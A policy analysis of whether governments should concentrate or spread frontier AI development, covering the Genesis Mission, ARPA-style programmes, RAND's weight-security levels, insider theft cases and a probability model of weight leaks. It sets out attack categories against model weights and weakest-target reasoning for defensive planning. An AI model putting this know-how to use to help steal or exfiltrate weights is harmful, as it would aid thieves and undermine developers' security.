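# Spreading frontier AI work across many organizations: security, resilience and proliferation trade-offs

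## What spreading frontier AI work across many performers means

Frontier AI work is the research, training and testing that produces AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. A handful of private companies do most of it, largely with investors' money. A government that wants to speed up the work or have more say in it can put it in one project under one leadership. It can also pay many companies, laboratories, contractors and universities to do parts of the work or to compete with one another. American policy writers have argued over this choice since 2024, usually with China in mind. Spreading the work gives spies more potential targets and overseers more places to monitor, but concentrating it makes a single project the target for anyone who wants to sabotage the work or seize the technology.

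A performer is an organization that a government pays or authorizes to do part of a research programme. The term is common at DARPA, the US Defense Department's agency for high-risk research, which has no laboratories of its own and relies on performers for everything it develops.

### How an ARPA-style programme works

DARPA was founded in 1958 as the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. The United States has since modelled agencies on it for energy (ARPA-E) and intelligence (IARPA). A programme manager picks a problem and sets the goals and milestones. The agency publishes an open call, which DARPA's *Contract Management* page calls a Broad Agency Announcement, and any capable organization may respond. The manager funds several teams on short contracts, follows their work closely, moves money towards the teams that succeed and stops funding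 the rest.

The managers are temporary too, typically serving less than five years, according to DARPA's *Program Managers* page. DARPA's 2016 web page *Our Research* reports about 100 managers running roughly 250 programmes, which lasted three to five years on average. In the National Academies' 2005 workshop report *Government/Industry/Academic Relationships for Technology Development*, a DARPA speaker described the agency's philosophy as finding entrepreneurial managers, protecting them from red tape, and ending projects as quickly as it starts them.

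SPRIND, Germany's federal agency for breakthrough innovation, is running an AI competition in stages. SPRIND (2026) announced in July that ten European teams each receive up to €3 million for a stage that ends in February 2027. A jury then keeps up to six teams and gives each another €8 million, and later keeps up to three and gives each another €15.5 million. If every stage fills up, the total is €124.5 million, and €45 million of that, more than a third, goes to the seven teams that the jury drops. A supporter of the method would call this money well spent, since nobody can tell at the outset which approach will work. But the seven teams also keep whatever they have learned. According to SPRIND's *Ten Teams Selected for Next Frontier AI* (2026), the agency will help the three winners raise up to €1 billion each to build AI laboratories that can compete internationally.

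The American counterpart keeps its teams further from building frontier models. In June 2026 DARPA and the National Science Foundation presented a programme in which university-led teams work on 15 research challenges, such as making AI behaviour understandable to operators and systems resistant to attack. Under the plan in DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), frontier companies provide models, computing power and expertise, and the programme revisits its challenges every six months. Projects range from $750,000 to $3 million or more and last up to one year, according to a follow-up post, *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*.

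A single government-led project puts one leadership in charge of one main effort. It can pool the best researchers and the largest computing cluster, and it has fewer places to secure. It also depends heavily on its leaders' judgement, because no outside team is working on the same problem. If the leaders want a comparison, they have to set up rival teams inside the project.

### The proposals

Three proposals for concentrating the work set the terms of the American debate:

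- In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress on the security side of trade with China, called in its *2024 Report to Congress* for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at least as good as humans at every cognitive task.
- Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted five months earlier, in *The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, that the leading laboratories would merge into a national effort by about 2027 or 2028 and that a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location.
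- Jeremie Harris and Edouard Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, written for their company Gladstone AI, planned a public-private partnership, probably under the Energy Department, to build AI far beyond human ability.

The Manhattan Project label is a little misleading, because none of the three has the government doing everything itself. The Commission asked Congress for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and for a "DX rating", a Defense Department designation that gives a project national priority for supplies. Aschenbrenner expected something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture, and thought literal nationalization possible but unnecessary. Most of the specialists Harris and Harris interviewed doubted that the government could run such a project day to day, and the two recommended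 that it supervise at a high level and closely monitor only security, control of the AI and the chain of command. Both sides of the argument therefore include contracts with companies, but they differ on whether one leadership makes the decisions and one team holds the finished model.

The clearest proposal for a broad programme is *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), by Matt Chessen, a fellow at the RAND research institute and former diplomat, and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They proposed a public, civilian-led programme open to the whole of society, modelled on the Apollo moon programme. By their figures, Apollo and the Manhattan Project each consumed about 0.4 percent of US output a year, so the disagreement between the two models is not about the size of the budget. They wanted federal money for technical approaches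 that private investors neglect, partly so that China could not surprise the United States with a different and better one. They also thought that trying to lock up AGI knowledge would probably fail, because the basic methods had already spread around the world. Yet they called the most expensive models national assets that need protection from theft, and did not explain how an open programme would protect them.

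The Federation of American Scientists, a US policy group, has a narrower plan. It would draw on "distributed talent" in universities, start-ups and AI companies for research on making AI secure and dependable, and the companies would share computing power and frontier models.

Cost limits how widely frontier AI work can be spread. Harris and Harris put the largest cloud companies' expected infrastructure spending in 2025 at $300 billion, roughly two thousand times the budget of SPRIND's whole competition. Even a well-funded distributed programme would probably have a few performers that train frontier models and many more that test them, study them or work on parts of the problem.

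### Weights and algorithmic insights

All these plans must protect two kinds of secret. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. Algorithmic insights are the techniques and know-how for building better models, held in code, documents and people's heads. In the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note that people generally can't isolate an insight as a single digital object, and that some insights can pass to an outsider through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. They count 44 ways of attacking algorithmic insights.

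A stolen weights file is useful at once. The thief skips the training run, the data collection and the developer's failed experiments, and can run the model without the developer's safety filters. In the security chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner compares this to the Nazis getting an exact duplicate of every bomb that Los Alamos made. This advantage fades as the developer trains successors, because the file holds only one finished model. Aschenbrenner thought that stealing the weights of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, would not help China much without the methods used to train it.

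A stolen algorithmic insight is useful only once the thief trains a model with it, which takes chips, data and engineers, but it then improves every later model as well. Aschenbrenner estimated that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result by about half an order of magnitude a year, or a factor of about 3.2. At that rate, two years of secrets would be equivalent to a cluster ten times as large, and four years to one a hundred times as large. The estimate extends a trend from before 2024, and it overstates the loss wherever the thief would have found the same technique without help.

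The distinction weakens once a model can do AI research, because a thief could then use stolen weights to produce new insights. Aschenbrenner worried most about this kind of theft. The prospect of such a model was already more than speculation in February 2025, when employees of frontier companies told Harris and Harris that AI had written as much as half of their company's code.

### Four things that can be spread

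Spreading frontier AI work can mean spreading permission to use a model, copies of its weights, the know-how for building it, or the computing sites. A programme can spread any one of these without the others.

Letting others use a model is the mildest way to spread frontier AI work. Users send requests, and the model stays on machines that the developer controls. In October, for example, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies were contributing tools and credits to the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department-led effort to speed up science with AI (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission Consortium*). Federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the effort by July (Stan, 2026). The dangers of this kind of access are misuse, stolen accounts and sensitive research data passing through a company's servers. The developer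 can watch for abuse and cut a user off. But this control also makes broad access poor insurance, since all users lose the model together if the developer fails or withdraws it.

Every copy of a model's weights is the whole model, so a thief needs only the worst-guarded holder, and nobody can reliably recall a file once it is out. RAND's scale of security levels for weights runs from SL1, which stops amateurs, to SL5, which could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the strongest states. A model with one copy at an SL2 site has roughly SL2 protection, however good the other sites are. In return, a second holder can keep the model running if the first loses it. Open release goes furthest by letting anyone download the weights, which shifts the concern from theft to what strangers do with the model. In Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models*, Nathan Lambert proposes the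 ATOM Project, under which the United States would invest in several clusters of at least 10,000 advanced chips each so that it can lead in open models.

Know-how moves with people. In 2024 Aschenbrenner wrote that thousands of people across the laboratories had access to the most important secrets, although he guessed that only dozens at a given laboratory needed the key details of any one breakthrough. RAND's main remedy is to divide a programme into compartments, each open only to people who need its information. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that the strictest versions would restrict remote work, travel and ordinary conversation among researchers. An ARPA-style programme instead spreads know-how, because its contracts are short, its managers rotate and some teams are dropped. Having know-how in several places helps with recovery, because people who understand the methods can build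 the next model, whereas a backup only restores the last one.

Computing sites are the easiest of the four to confuse with the others, since one project can own many sites and many performers can rent space at one. Harris and Harris considered splitting a single project's cluster among campuses in different states, but intelligence specialists told them that the links between campuses would be too vulnerable, even over dedicated fibre. That objection does not apply to separate performers with separate clusters. Everyone Harris and Harris asked also agreed that a cluster this large would use too much energy to hide from foreign governments, so a project on one site would be a known target. Adding sites helps less if they all depend on the same suppliers. American data centres rely on Chinese manufacturers for key components and on Taiwan for most AI chips, so a flaw in those parts or a blockade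 could disable several performers at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

### Four questions for every case

We can compare programmes as different as the Manhattan Project and a university grant scheme by asking the same questions about each: what leaks, who oversees the work, what survives a loss, and who can seize control.

"What leaks" covers both how likely a secret is to be lost and what kind of secret it is, since losing a weights file does different damage from losing a technique. It also covers insiders, the people with authorized access who leak, steal or sabotage by choice, under pressure or by mistake.

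Spreading the work across many performers gives oversight more organizations to cover. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) lists what a single government project would need, including a board with legal power to block new training runs. Leadership would also receive reports at regular intervals, after every set increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows one of a list of dangerous abilities. With ten performers, either each one needs its own board and reporting system or one overseer needs access to all ten. Harris and Harris heard repeatedly that some laboratories already filter what they tell the government.

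What survives a loss depends on which of the four things the programme has spread and on whether the performers are independent. For example, two laboratories that run the same software can fail at the same time.

A programme can be captured, meaning that a small group gains control of it and uses it for its own ends. Writers on both sides of the centralization debate fear this but draw opposite conclusions. Aschenbrenner worried about chief executives with the power to overthrow a government, and wanted the constitutional chain of command to take charge. Harris and Harris wanted safeguards like those on nuclear weapons, so that no person or group could use the technology unchecked. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, from the research group Forethought, compared one Western project with several and called the overall balance very unclear. It tentatively guessed that centralizing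 would be bad because it would concentrate power.

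## The Genesis Mission: AI research spread across US laboratories, companies and universities

The Genesis Mission is the largest distributed AI programme that the US government now runs, with teams at national laboratories, universities and companies. President Donald Trump launched it on 24 November 2025 with Executive Order 14363. The text of the order, the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), compares the effort with the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The mission is organized very differently, though, with nearly 300 teams working on separate problems at their own institutions and sharing a computing platform that the Energy Department runs.

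Under the order, the energy secretary, Chris Wright, carries out the mission, while the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, provides general leadership and coordinates the other agencies. Darío Gil, the Department of Energy's under secretary for science, directs the mission. According to the Department of Energy (2026), the mission should make American research and engineering twice as productive and influential within ten years.

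### How the department picks its teams

Within weeks of the order, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Nvidia were among 24 organizations with collaboration agreements, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*. In February 2026 the department added the Genesis Mission Consortium, a membership body with working groups on topics such as model validation, data standards and computing. By July its members included all 17 of the department's national laboratories, five nuclear weapons plants and sites, and 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropies. Around 70 organizations were participating by November, according to Gil, cited in Wilkinson (2026), *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*.

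Research teams get their money through open competition. In March the Department of Energy issued a $293 million call for proposals. Phase I pays $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months, and Phase II pays $6 million to $15 million over three years. A Phase II team has to include a national laboratory and a company, according to *Genesis Mission*, Mississippi State University's page for applicants. Successful Phase I teams can compete for Phase II money later. This resembles the staged competitions at DARPA and SPRIND, but most of the teams are not rivals. The call covered 21 challenge topics and roughly 99 focus areas, or about three projects for each area.

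The department received more than 5,000 proposals, Nvidia said in a blog post on which EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects* (2026) reported. On 22 July it selected 278, and the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) has a breakdown by type of institution:

| Type of institution | Awards it leads | Institutions taking part |
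|---|---|---|
| National laboratories | 87 | 16 |
| Universities | 168 | 142 |
| Companies | 19 | 157 |
| Nonprofits | 4 | 13 |
| Other | 0 | 14 |

Universities lead most of the work, but companies are the largest group of participants. The largest project, on nuclear energy, is a three-year, $60 million investment, four times the normal maximum for Phase II. The department selected all of these projects for negotiation and kept the right to cancel any of them before paying.

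In October the department added 12 Phase II awards worth $159 million and six Phase I awards. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports 297 projects in the first-year cohort, although the two announcements add up to 296. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI.) The July awards totaled $250 million, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026). Together the two rounds come to a little over $400 million, well above the amount in the original call, and average about $1.4 million per project.

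### What the billions count

The headline figure of "more than $5 billion", from the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), covers commitments by more than 15 federal agencies, including research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and research facilities. The White House did not break the total down or say how much of it was new money. Even if the total includes all 297 projects, they account for less than a tenth of it.

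Eleven companies have promised the consortium AI tools and computing credits valued at $2.4 billion. Wilkinson took the figure from a White House announcement in October and reported that Nvidia had promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. The two chipmakers therefore account for more than 60 percent of the total. The Energy Department's July figure was over $800 million and also included scientific expertise and some direct funding. In November the total for industry was $2.5 billion, so the October figure probably includes most of the July one. Credits are worth less than the same sum in cash because a team can spend them only on the donor's products, presumably at the donor's prices.

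Both chambers of Congress rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate committee's draft would cap Genesis-related work in three offices at about $468 million. The department is running on last year's funding levels until 11 December. If the Senate figure holds, the companies will have promised more than five times what Congress provides for the year, although they may spread their contributions over several years. Gil told Wilkinson that the mission was "limited by funding" and could not reach its intended scale unless Congress adopted it as its own.

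### What an outside team receives

A team logs in to the platform through a single sign-on, then uses the department's Model Access Gateway to pick a model and generate a key, a string of characters that identifies the account. The team's software sends requests to the model with that key. The platform also provides tokens, the units of text by which AI companies measure and charge for use. In its July demonstration, the department emphasized that researchers would not have to wait for procurement.

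Teams get computing time from the national laboratories' supercomputers, partner facilities and the companies' cloud credits. They can use laboratory datasets and simulation agents, and connect their own tools. Another service, the American Science Cloud, will host AI models and scientific data and distribute them to researchers, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science*.

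The companies do not appear to be contributing the weights of their frontier models. The department and its partners describe their contributions as model access, tokens and credits. But the order directs the secretary to develop model-sharing agreements, so institutions may share some weights with each other, most likely those of specialized scientific models.

The Department of Energy plans to give away the weights of one general-purpose model for science, Genesis-Science-1. The model will be the first product of the Genesis Open Models Initiative, which the department launched in August. The department is developing it with Arcee AI, an American company that builds open-weight models and whose largest earlier model has 400 billion weights. The release will also include a technical report. The department's *About Genesis-Science-1* justifies the release partly on grounds of resilience.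 A laboratory that holds the weights can keep the same version for years and does not depend permanently on a company's servers. It also becomes responsible for permissions, audit logs and the other controls that a company would otherwise run.

The Department of Energy (2026) invites universities, laboratories and companies to contribute scientific text, code, practice tasks and tests for the model's training, in rounds about three months apart. Reviewers put each offer through five checks, including one on rights and handling. That check is important because anyone will be able to download the finished model and try to extract what it has learned, including any sensitive material in the training data.

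### Vetting, cybersecurity and data

Under the order, the platform must meet classification, supply-chain and federal cybersecurity requirements. For outside collaborators, the secretary must implement "uniform and stringent" processes for data access and cybersecurity, including compliance with export controls, and must establish the "highest standards of vetting and authorization" for users. These duties have no deadline, unlike much of the rest of the order, which gave the secretary 90 days to identify the government's available computers, 120 days to plan how to bring in outside datasets, and 270 days to try to demonstrate a working platform.

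The secretary must also send the president a yearly report on the platform's status, users, research results and partnerships. The report need not cover security incidents or vetting results. The order only encourages other agencies that contribute data to adopt "appropriate risk-based" security measures.

Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025), in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, pointed out that the order left open who could use the platform and how the department would vet them. They expected the mission to begin with federal researchers and a small group of partners, and thought that managing access would become far harder if the mission grew. It grew quickly, and eight months after the order, 342 institutions were part of the first round of awards.

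Little public information is available about how the department applies these rules, and the clearest part concerns sign-on. The platform uses federated identity, which generally means that users log in with an account from their home institution and the platform relies on that institution to confirm who they are. This is convenient and common in research computing, but it makes the platform's security depend partly on how well each university or company protects its own accounts. Someone who stole a researcher's login could use up tokens, query a frontier model in the researcher's name or copy any data the account can reach. The July award announcement describes what the teams will receive but not how the department checks the individuals on them.

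The rules on data may still be taking shape. When the department launched the consortium, FedScoop reported that the working groups would cover data governance, compliance standards and data sharing among institutions. Those groups include the companies and laboratories that will have to follow the rules, which helps produce workable rules but perhaps not the strictest ones.

The most detailed public description of controls covers Genesis-Science-1. Approved tools will run in sandboxes, closed environments where a mistake cannot spread, and the system will record the prompts, tool calls, code changes and datasets in each run. People will approve decisions that involve safety, security, publication or resource use, and the model will not have blanket access to the department's systems. These controls are sensible but apply only to runs inside the department's own system.

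The security risk depends on the data. The mission's challenges include speeding up the design and certification of nuclear weapon components, and training models on veterans' health records and genetic data. Classification rules should keep most university teams away from the weapons work. The health data are more exposed to common security failures in a large research network, such as an account with too many permissions or a copy stored on the wrong machine.

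### The dispute over research money

Some of the criticism is about where the money comes from. Zhang (2026) reports in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, an article for the American Institute of Physics, that Gil disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis. An executive order cannot create new funding, as Sokhansanj and Arnold noted, and Congress has not passed a 2027 budget for the mission. Six of the department's offices, including those for basic science and nuclear energy, issued the call for proposals together, according to *The Genesis Mission*, a New Jersey Institute of Technology page for applicants. At least some of the award money therefore probably came from budgets that would otherwise have paid for other research.

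Whether this amounts to diversion depends on what the offices would have funded instead. A supporter of Genesis could say that the department is funding the same science by a faster method, since a fusion project that uses AI is still a fusion project. A physicist whose grant has lapsed may disagree. The dispute is sharper because the whole budget is shrinking. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that lawmakers questioned Kratsios about cuts on the day he unveiled the $5 billion, and that he said overall federal research funding would fall in 2027.

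Sokhansanj and Arnold were concerned about oversight of dangerous research. Federal rules can clearly govern work that the government funds, but it is less clear what they can do about a private scientist who takes a federal model or dataset and runs experiments independently. This is a particular worry in biology, where better tools could also make it easier to enhance a pathogen. Several updates to federal biosafety policy were unfinished when the order came out, and Sokhansanj and Arnold saw Genesis as a good occasion to finish them.

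### Using frontier models or building them

Most of the projects apply AI to a scientific problem. In the October round, for example, Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building a digital twin (a detailed simulation) of its fusion machine, and Fermilab is using AI to design chips that can survive radiation and extreme cold. Some teams help build models. The University of California San Diego is enlarging a database of RNA structures fivefold to train models on, and the University of Washington is developing tools that predict and design enzymes. These models are specialized, so a thief would usually gain much less from one than from a frontier model. A strong model for designing biological molecules could be an exception.

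Genesis is therefore a large test, mainly of distributing the use of frontier AI. If the department publishes what it learns, Genesis could provide good evidence on whether a government can vet people at hundreds of institutions, notice a stolen account and keep sensitive datasets apart. It can't provide much evidence on the risk of weights being stolen when several organizations hold the same frontier model, because the companies apparently keep the weights to themselves. It also can't provide much on how training methods leak between rival developers, because the teams mostly receive finished models.

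It is also a limited test of resilience. A team that can choose among several companies' models could switch if one company failed or withdrew. But all the teams use the same sign-on, so a fault or attack there could lock out many of them at once. If the companies all stopped providing models, the teams would know how to use a frontier model in their field but not how to train a new one.

The Open Models Initiative comes closest to distributed development, since many institutions will supply data, practice tasks and tests, and anyone will be able to get a copy of the resulting model. But Arcee is the main builder of the first model. That model is meant to be useful in laboratories, and it need not match the strongest commercial models to do that.

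## How leak risk grows with the number of people and organizations holding model weights

The companies that supply the Genesis Mission apparently don't share their frontier weights. If a government wanted several developers to be able to continue after one failed, it would have to accept several holders of frontier weights. Each new holder adds staff, buildings and suppliers, but nobody has good data on how quickly the risk of a leak grows. The best available evidence is a catalogue of attacks, a handful of documented cases and simple arithmetic.

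### RAND's 38 attacks and five security levels

The usual starting point is a 2024 RAND report on securing model weights, for which Sella Nevo and five co-authors interviewed 32 people, including government security specialists and senior security staff at frontier AI companies. The report lists 38 attack vectors, or ways of stealing weights, in nine categories. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them against real systems. The list ranges from routine methods, such as phishing or exploiting outdated software, to a military takeover of the building. Five of the vectors work through people: bribery, extortion, placing a trained candidate in a job, gaining leverage over the organization, and paying its leaders for access.

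Several of these attacks get easier as more organizations hold the weights. Attackers have more chances to find a less secure copy, and they have more suppliers to go through because each organization brings its own contractors. Thieves robbed the American retailer Target by breaking into its heating and air-conditioning contractor and using the contractor's access to Target's network.

RAND also estimated which attackers could carry out each attack, and built its five security levels on those estimates.

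| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Not specified |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest states | 8 |

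Defenses need many layers because strong states hold many software flaws that nobody else has found, and each flaw may get them through one layer. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 could not yet be reached, and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. SL3 is the lowest level that treats an organization's own staff as a threat, although RAND considered insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2.

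### How many people need access

The experts agreed that insiders are a serious danger but disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless a developer drastically cut the number of people with authorized access, for example to "the low tens". Others thought a cut that deep was unnecessary, impractical or not worth the drawbacks.

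According to the RAND report, restricted interfaces can ease much of the conflict between security and research, which makes headcount less important than what each person can do with the weights. Most researchers need to run or adjust a model, and few need to read the whole file. At security level 3 (SL3), authorized users work only through software that makes the weights hard to copy. SL4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave. Because frontier models take up terabytes, such a limit can greatly slow theft. At one megabyte a second, a two-terabyte file would take 23 days to copy out. Experts disagreed about this limit. Some thought it very useful, while others thought it would fail to stop thieves and would badly hamper legitimate work.

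Even with a restricted interface, some people need deeper access to build it, run the servers and hold the encryption keys. RAND also heard about "break glass" access, which lets certain operations or legal staff bypass the normal defences in an emergency. Limiting deeper access to people numbering in the low tens may be realistic, even if hundreds use the model through the interface. The two camps may therefore disagree less than they seem to.

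### What developers say about their own security

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the independent AI evaluator METR, found commitments to protect model weights in 11 company policies, but these commitments vary in strength. An outside analysis from 2025, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, found that only Anthropic said it wanted to protect weights against states. Google DeepMind planned to reach at most SL4, and only for AI that could fully automate AI research at a competitive cost. OpenAI had not yet written its standard.

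In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said it protected the weights of its strongest models against most non-state attackers, such as criminals, activists and corporate spies. It excluded state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who had persistent access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary access. Anthropic wrote that defending against these insiders and against states would take more investment than it had yet made.

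Anthropic therefore did not claim to be able to stop the people it trusted with the weights. Its controls still make theft harder for them. A second employee has to approve each request for access, limits on outgoing data slow copying, and technical blocks stop anyone writing the weights to outside storage. Anthropic published a newer Risk Report in August, so its position may have changed. But the February wording casts some doubt on the commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap*, which rated frontier companies at roughly SL3, because a company at that level should be able to stop insiders.

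The number of people with access is harder to find. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, but it did not say how many remained. Because automated accounts can also have access, any count of who can reach the weights now has to include software, such as AI agents that act for employees.

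Several organizations may hold even a single developer's model. In February Anthropic offered Claude Opus 4.6, then its best model, through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as well as its own. An essay titled *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that "insiders" can't reasonably include everyone at those cloud companies who has persistent access to the machines. If so, Anthropic's commitment to stop most thieves covers them too, and the essay argues that Anthropic probably doesn't meet it. A defender of the company can answer that cloud staff may have physical access to the machines without authorized access to the weights, and that Anthropic's protections cover such people.

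The security of hosting companies matters more when a public model and a restricted one share the same weights. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on that report, the public model Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, which Anthropic limits to invited users because of its hacking ability. The main difference is that Fable 5 runs behind broader filters. A thief who copied the weights from a company hosting the public version would therefore have the restricted model as well.

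### Insiders and what they took

The best-documented insider case at an AI company is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in May 2019. He started stealing three years later, when an early-stage Chinese technology company was courting him, according to prosecutors cited in Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). According to trial evidence summarized in China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. He also founded a company in China, Zhisuan, and told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files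 to his own computer.

Ding took know-how rather than model weights. The government counted 105 of the documents as trade secrets covering the design of Google's AI chips and how it combines them into supercomputers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*. His lawyers described the files as personal notes, and prosecutors offered no evidence that he had passed the secrets to anyone, The Wire China reported.

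A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, but he let the theft counts stand. Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding is appealing. In October the State Department placed sanctions on Zhisuan and four entities linked to MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up investor.

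Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the ruling as calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Yet the thief copied files for about a year at one of the world's most experienced technology companies, and was still working there eight months later. This is worrying for a distributed programme, because a performer with a small security team would probably do no better at catching one.

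Google had lost secrets to an employee before. Anthony Levandowski, who worked on its self-driving cars and later became an Uber executive, pleaded guilty to one of 33 counts of trade-secret theft. He received an 18-month prison sentence, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021.

The known insiders at Anthropic were contractors who gained unauthorized access to its models. In April 2026 an outside tip led the company to a few workers at its data-labelling suppliers, who had exploited a flaw to get a key to the models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. The flaw remained open for several weeks. Anthropic contained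 the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took weights or customer data. This appears to be the incident in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), which describes a private online forum whose members got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. If so, a few contractors gave access to people whom neither Anthropic nor the suppliers had vetted.

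RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Its examples are a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Both developers had shared the weights with other organizations. Meta had given them to outside researchers who applied, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer. Neither company was guarding its model as a national secret, so the cases are weak evidence of how well a determined developer could protect one, but they do show how hard it is to control copies held by others.

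### A formula for the chance of a leak

Suppose that N people can reach a model's weights, and that each of them leaks the file in a given year with probability p, whether by choice, under pressure or by mistake. Suppose also that m organizations hold the weights and that outsiders break into each with probability q. If all these events are independent, the chance of at least one leak in a year is

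1 − (1 − p)^N × (1 − q)^m

The chance that none of the people leak is (1 − p)^N, and the chance that every organization keeps outsiders out is (1 − q)^m. Their product is the chance of a year without a leak.

Suppose that each year, every person with access to the weights has a 0.1% chance of leaking them, and every organization holding them has a separate 5% chance of a leak. These numbers are invented, since nobody has measured either one. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 22% with 200 people in one organization. Spreading the same 200 people over three organizations raises it to 30%, and over ten to 51%. Over three years, the chance is 53% with one organization and 88% with ten.

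With these numbers, one more organization adds as much risk as about 51 more people. Other invented numbers give very different results:

| Assumptions | 1 organization | 3 organizations | 10 organizations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 people in total, p = 0.1%, q = 5% | 22% | 30% | 51% |
| The same, but p = 0.01% | 7% | 16% | 41% |
| The same, but p = 1% | 87% | 89% | 92% |
| The same, but q = 1% | 19% | 21% | 26% |
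| The same, but q = 20% | 35% | 58% | 91% |
| 200 people in each organization, p = 0.1%, q = 5% | 22% | 53% | 92% |

If one person in a hundred leaks each year, a leak is very likely among 200 people, and the number of organizations hardly matters. If one in ten thousand does, break-ins account for most of the risk. The last row is probably the most realistic for a distributed programme, because each organization needs its own engineers and administrators. Spreading the weights therefore increases both the number of people with access (N) and the number of organizations (m).

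The Google cases give a very rough check on p. Google has had two convicted thieves in about a decade and more than 100,000 employees for much of that time, which works out to around two per million employees a year, about 500 times lower than 0.1%. The true figure for people with access to the weights must be higher, though nobody knows by how much. Most employees can't reach anything worth stealing, convictions cover only the thieves who got caught, and foreign intelligence services have a strong reason to concentrate on the few people who can reach the weights.

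The formula also clarifies the dispute between RAND's experts. An interface that makes each of 200 people ten times less likely to leak the weights has the same effect as cutting the access list to 20 people. With one organization, either step lowers the risk from 22% to about 7%. With ten, it lowers the risk only from 51% to 41%, because most of the risk comes from break-ins. A government that gives weights to many organizations can't make up for the added break-in risk by shortening the access lists.

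### Shared flaws, budgets and the weakest target

The formula treats break-ins as independent, but performers often use the same cloud companies, chips and software. If 2 of the 5 percentage points come from a flaw that all ten organizations share, the chance of at least one leak falls from 51% to 41%, because some break-ins would happen together. But each organization is as likely to lose its weights as before, and the chance that all ten lose theirs at once rises from practically zero to 2% a year. Attackers also have reason to spend more on finding a shared flaw, because they can use it ten times.

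A shared supplier can also be safer than ten separate ones if its security is good enough to reduce q, each organization's own chance of a leak, by more than the added risk from a flaw they all share.

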